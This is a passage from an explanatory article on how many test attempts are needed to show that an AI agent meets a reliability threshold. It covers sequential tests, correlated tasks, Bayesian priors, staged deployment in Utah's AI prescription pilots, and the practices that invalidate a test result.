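An acceptance test can therefore accept a bad agent or reject a good one, and the formula limits only the chance of accepting a bad one. The symbol α is used for both errors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses it for the chance of rejecting a good system, while Kalra and Paddock use it for the chance of accepting a bad one. A buyer who reads that a supplier's test had "α = 5%" should ask which error it refers to.

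Allowing a few failures protects good agents, but the test has to be longer. For a 99% threshold at 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Attempts | 99.5% agent passes | 99.9% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |

If an attempt costs $4 and checking its result costs $30, the shortest of these tests costs about $10,000 and the longest about $58,000. A company that expects its agent to exceed the threshold only slightly may be better off spending the money on improving the agent.

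The company has to choose how many failures to allow before it starts the test. Suppose it plans 299 attempts with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and runs another 174 attempts because a 473-attempt test allows one. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can now pass with no failures in 299 attempts or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the company check the results after every attempt, because its stopping rule accounts for these repeated checks. The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how likely the results would be from a good agent and from a bad one. If a good agent succeeds on 99.9% of attempts and a bad one on 99%, a success is slightly more likely from the good agent, and a failure is ten times as likely from the bad one. The company multiplies these ratios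 together for all the attempts so far and stops when the results are at least 19 times as likely from one agent as from the other.

In practice, the company can write this as a short rule:

- Accept the agent after 326 successes without a failure. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 254.
- Reject it if the second failure comes within the first 185 attempts or the third within the first 440, and so on, adding about 255 attempts for each further failure.

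An agent that is 99.9% reliable passes this test about 98% of the time and needs about 415 attempts on average. A 99% agent passes about 5% of the time and needs about 250. The fixed test that allows two failures has almost the same error rates, but a good agent has to complete all 628 attempts. The saving in attempts is smaller for bad agents, because the company can also end the fixed test at the third failure. Borderline agents need more attempts to judge, sometimes well over 628.

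### Different tasks count for more than repeats

All these numbers are valid only if attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 95% of a company's tasks and always fails on the other 5%. If the company picks 30 tasks and runs each ten times, the agent has a 21% chance of succeeding on all 300 attempts, a result that would seem to prove 99% reliability. With 299 different tasks, its chance of succeeding on all of them would be about one in five million.

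The value of repeats depends on ρ, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. For estimating an average success rate, *m* attempts at each of *T* tasks are worth about

mT / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. The agent just described has a ρ of 1, so its ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are worth only 30. The example agent from earlier sections, which has an even chance of success on a third of its 90 tasks, has a ρ of two-thirds. Six attempts by that agent at each of 50 tasks are worth about 69 independent attempts. However often the company repeated the 50 tasks, they could never be worth more than 75.

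Different tasks can also be closely related, such as five versions of the same bug. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks agents pose when working on a user's files, handles this by resampling whole families of cases instead of single runs. This method doesn't work if the agent never fails, because every resample then has a 100% success rate and the margin of error shrinks to zero. In that case the company can use the zero-failure formula and count each family of related tasks once. Fifty families without a failure support a success rate of about 94%.

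Attempts at unrelated tasks can still be correlated, for example if they share a server or if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accepts that assuming independence can be reasonable when the system and its surroundings are effectively reset between uses. But in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a record without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some. A likely reason is that a tester would also see a perfect record if successes came in long streaks and the first streak hadn't ended yet.

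The exception is a recurring job, such as a nightly report, which the company should test many times with different data.

### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

The METR researcher estimates that each range of task lengths needs about 300 tasks, very close to the 299 that the zero-failure test requires. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks. The researcher asks for highly diverse tasks because a narrow set could miss the kind that the agent would fail in real use.

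Label errors matter more as the threshold rises. If the success test wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, a perfect agent has a 5% chance of passing the 299-attempt test. If it wrongly rejects 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so the researcher wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to be mislabelled.

A check can also miss failures, which makes an agent look more reliable than it is. If the check catches only 80% of failures, a company that wants to show a 99% success rate needs 373 attempts without a detected failure, instead of the 299 it would need if the check caught every failure.

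### What engineers could not prove by testing

Other industries reached the limits of this kind of testing long ago. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as an attempt, and then calculated two harder tests. All use 95% confidence and US figures for human drivers from 2013:

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
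| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. The 11-billion-mile test would need only 5 billion miles if the company accepted a 50% chance of missing a real improvement. A smaller improvement would take more miles to show, 215 billion if the cars had only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers.

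The table helps explain why Waymo's 56.7 million miles were enough to show fewer injuries but too few to measure deaths well. Similarly, a company can usually measure how often its AI agent produces a wrong result, but it may not be able to measure how often severe events occur.

Flight software has even stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed once would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

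Testing takes less time if the system acts less often and a tester can simulate each occasion quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years in Butler and Finelli's calculation shrink to 16 days. They point out that real-time systems are rarely like this, but some agents may be. A company whose agent closes the accounts once a month could test it on hundreds of past and invented months within days, if it had enough realistic data.

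Fixing failures found during the test brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military command system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer and removing each one helps less.

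Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a perfect record predicts. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is and sees it run for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running as long again without a failure. So an agent that has just passed the 299-attempt test has about a 50% chance of getting through the next 299 tasks without a failure. A manager who wanted a 95% chance of no failures could rely on it only for the next 15 tasks.

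Some later writers took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody can show a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejects this reading and says the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, so the limit increasingly depended on how far people could trust the simulation and the program that marked its results. Testing AI agents raises the same difficulty, since running an agent 3,000 times is much easier than marking 3,000 results correctly.

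### Adding what the company already knows

An agent that passes a test at 95% confidence may be less than 95% likely to meet the threshold. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which ten never fail and 90 succeed just under 99% of the time. All ten perfect agents pass the 299-attempt test, along with about 4.5 of the others on average. Nearly a third of the agents that pass therefore don't meet the threshold.

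Bayesian methods combine the test results with what the company believed beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used a Bayesian method to reconsider Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 275 million miles. An assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. The cars then need 69 million miles without a death if the prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

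The same calculation works for a 99% threshold. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that the agent fails on at most one task in 10,000, the agent needs only 76 successes in a row, compared with 517 if the company is 10% confident.

This is a real saving, but the company has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could justify such confidence in a car by giving it a simple backup system that they can verify by conventional methods. An equivalent for an agent might be a refund cap enforced by ordinary code. Confidence in the language model itself is much harder to defend, and a good benchmark score on other tasks would not be enough.

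Zhao and colleagues' method can also be much stricter than the standard one once failures occur. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a death rate 20% below human drivers' takes about 5 billion miles, over which the cars could be expected to cause about 43 deaths. With that many deaths, Zhao and colleagues would require 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. One of them wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on prior confidence.

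### Accepting an agent in stages

A company that can't prove its agent is reliable enough before deployment can limit how much depends on the agent at first. Aviation works this way to some extent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may have made only about 1,000 test flights before approval, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights in service. Regulators can't establish beforehand that the aircraft will last through that many flights. They need enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft will be flying. If nothing goes wrong, those months provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

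Utah is reducing physician review in stages for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in October 2026, in which its AI can choose from a short list of creams and other topical treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

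Suppose the physicians never find a serious error. The zero-failure formula then gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

| Point in the pilot | Patients reviewed | Serious error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| End of approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| End of full review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| After 26 weekly samples of 20 | 1,020 | 0.3% |

The sample size of 20 is an assumption for illustration. The limits also assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice 80%, the limit after 500 patients is about 0.75%.

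A 3% limit would be a weak basis for letting the AI prescribe unsupervised, but moving to later review is sensible because a physician still checks every decision. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other information would give only a 20% chance that the next 400 patients would also pass without a serious error. Nolla presumably has other evidence from its own tests, so the real chance may be much higher. A later review can't stop a bad prescription, but a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. For drugs that can do irreversible harm, the company should keep requiring approval in advance for far more than 100 patients.

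After the 500th patient, the weekly sample is mainly useful for detecting changes. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, and two weeks' samples would have an 87% chance. If the update made 1% wrong, it would take about 15 weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of including one.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random samples of about 10%. Reviewing each class separately makes sense because an AI that handles blood pressure drugs well could still make mistakes with antidepressants. Finding no errors in 250 renewals would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate in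 that class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and later review of the next 1,000. If those patients were spread over all 192 drugs in the pilot, there would be very little evidence about any one drug.

An agent's measured reliability can depend on who reviews its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve, and counting approval by either physician raised the figure to 97%. Reviewing only the disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, so a fair check would also give the second physician a sample of the renewals that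 the first had approved. Many of the disputes were requests for more information, so neither figure measures how often a renewal would have harmed someone.

The figures also leave out the 28% of cases in which the AI did not recommend a renewal. Wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly withholding one are different failures, so the pilot should record them separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when records don't distinguish types of failure, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

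A company that accepts an agent in stages should decide beforehand what would end a stage early. For example, the rule might be that after one serious error in the first 100 patients, every later prescription goes back to a physician until someone has found the cause. Without such a rule, the people who want the pilot to continue will decide whether the error counts.

### What cancels a result

A test result applies to the agent, tools and tasks that the company tested. The contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), covers only the use that Nolla described in its proposal, and all the parties must sign a written approval for any amendment. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised a concern about the Doctronic pilot. She warned that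 suppliers may significantly change a tool after it is accepted, without the same scrutiny.

A new model version is the most important change. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version of a self-driving car would need after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The table gives their figures, together with the same calculation for an agent whose old version had 76 successes in a row and now faces the same 99% threshold:

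| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further successes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 20 |
| 80% | 170 million | 192 |

If a company is 80% confident that a new version of an agent is no worse than the old one, it needs to test the new version more than it tested the old one. The old version needed less testing because the company had a stronger belief about it, namely that it was far better than required. New models are usually better on average, but a company can rarely be 99% sure that one is no worse at its own tasks, so a full new test is normally the safest choice.

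Fixing even a small fault can also invalidate a test result. Suppose an agent fails on four of 299 tasks, the company rewrites its instructions to fix those four, and the agent then succeeds on all 299. The second score is not evidence of 99% reliability, because the company has fitted the instructions to these tasks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. The company therefore needs fresh tasks for the new test. It can still use the old ones as a quick check for a drop in reliability, since rerunning 59 of them has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure if the agent now fails on 5% of them.

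Some old evidence can still be useful after an agent's tools or tasks change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either reusing such evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces about 120 summer ones. That figure depends on their assumptions, and they changed only the conditions, not the car. It would overstate the value of the old record for a company that moves its agent to harder work or gives it access to a payment system, where that record may be worth nothing.

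The agent may also change before a long test is finished. At 20 tasks a day, the 2,995 attempts needed for a 99.9% threshold would take five months. The company would have to keep using the same model version throughout, even if its supplier released a better one.

Finally, a company can invalidate its test by choosing the threshold after seeing the data. If it calculated from the cost of failures that it needed a 99% success rate, and the agent then fails twice in 299 attempts, the company can report that the results support a success rate of at least about 97.9% at 95% confidence. It can't lower the threshold to 97.9% and say the agent passed.

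Choosing the tasks after seeing the results is just as misleading. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 90% on each of 20 kinds of task, and the company makes 29 attempts at each kind. There is a 62% chance that the agent will have a perfect record on at least one kind, which would look like proof that its success rate there is above 90%. Waiting for a good streak has the same effect. An agent with a 99% success rate will take about 1,900 attempts on average to produce 299 successes in a row, so a company that reports only the streak can appear to prove that the agent meets the threshold when it has failed about 19 times.
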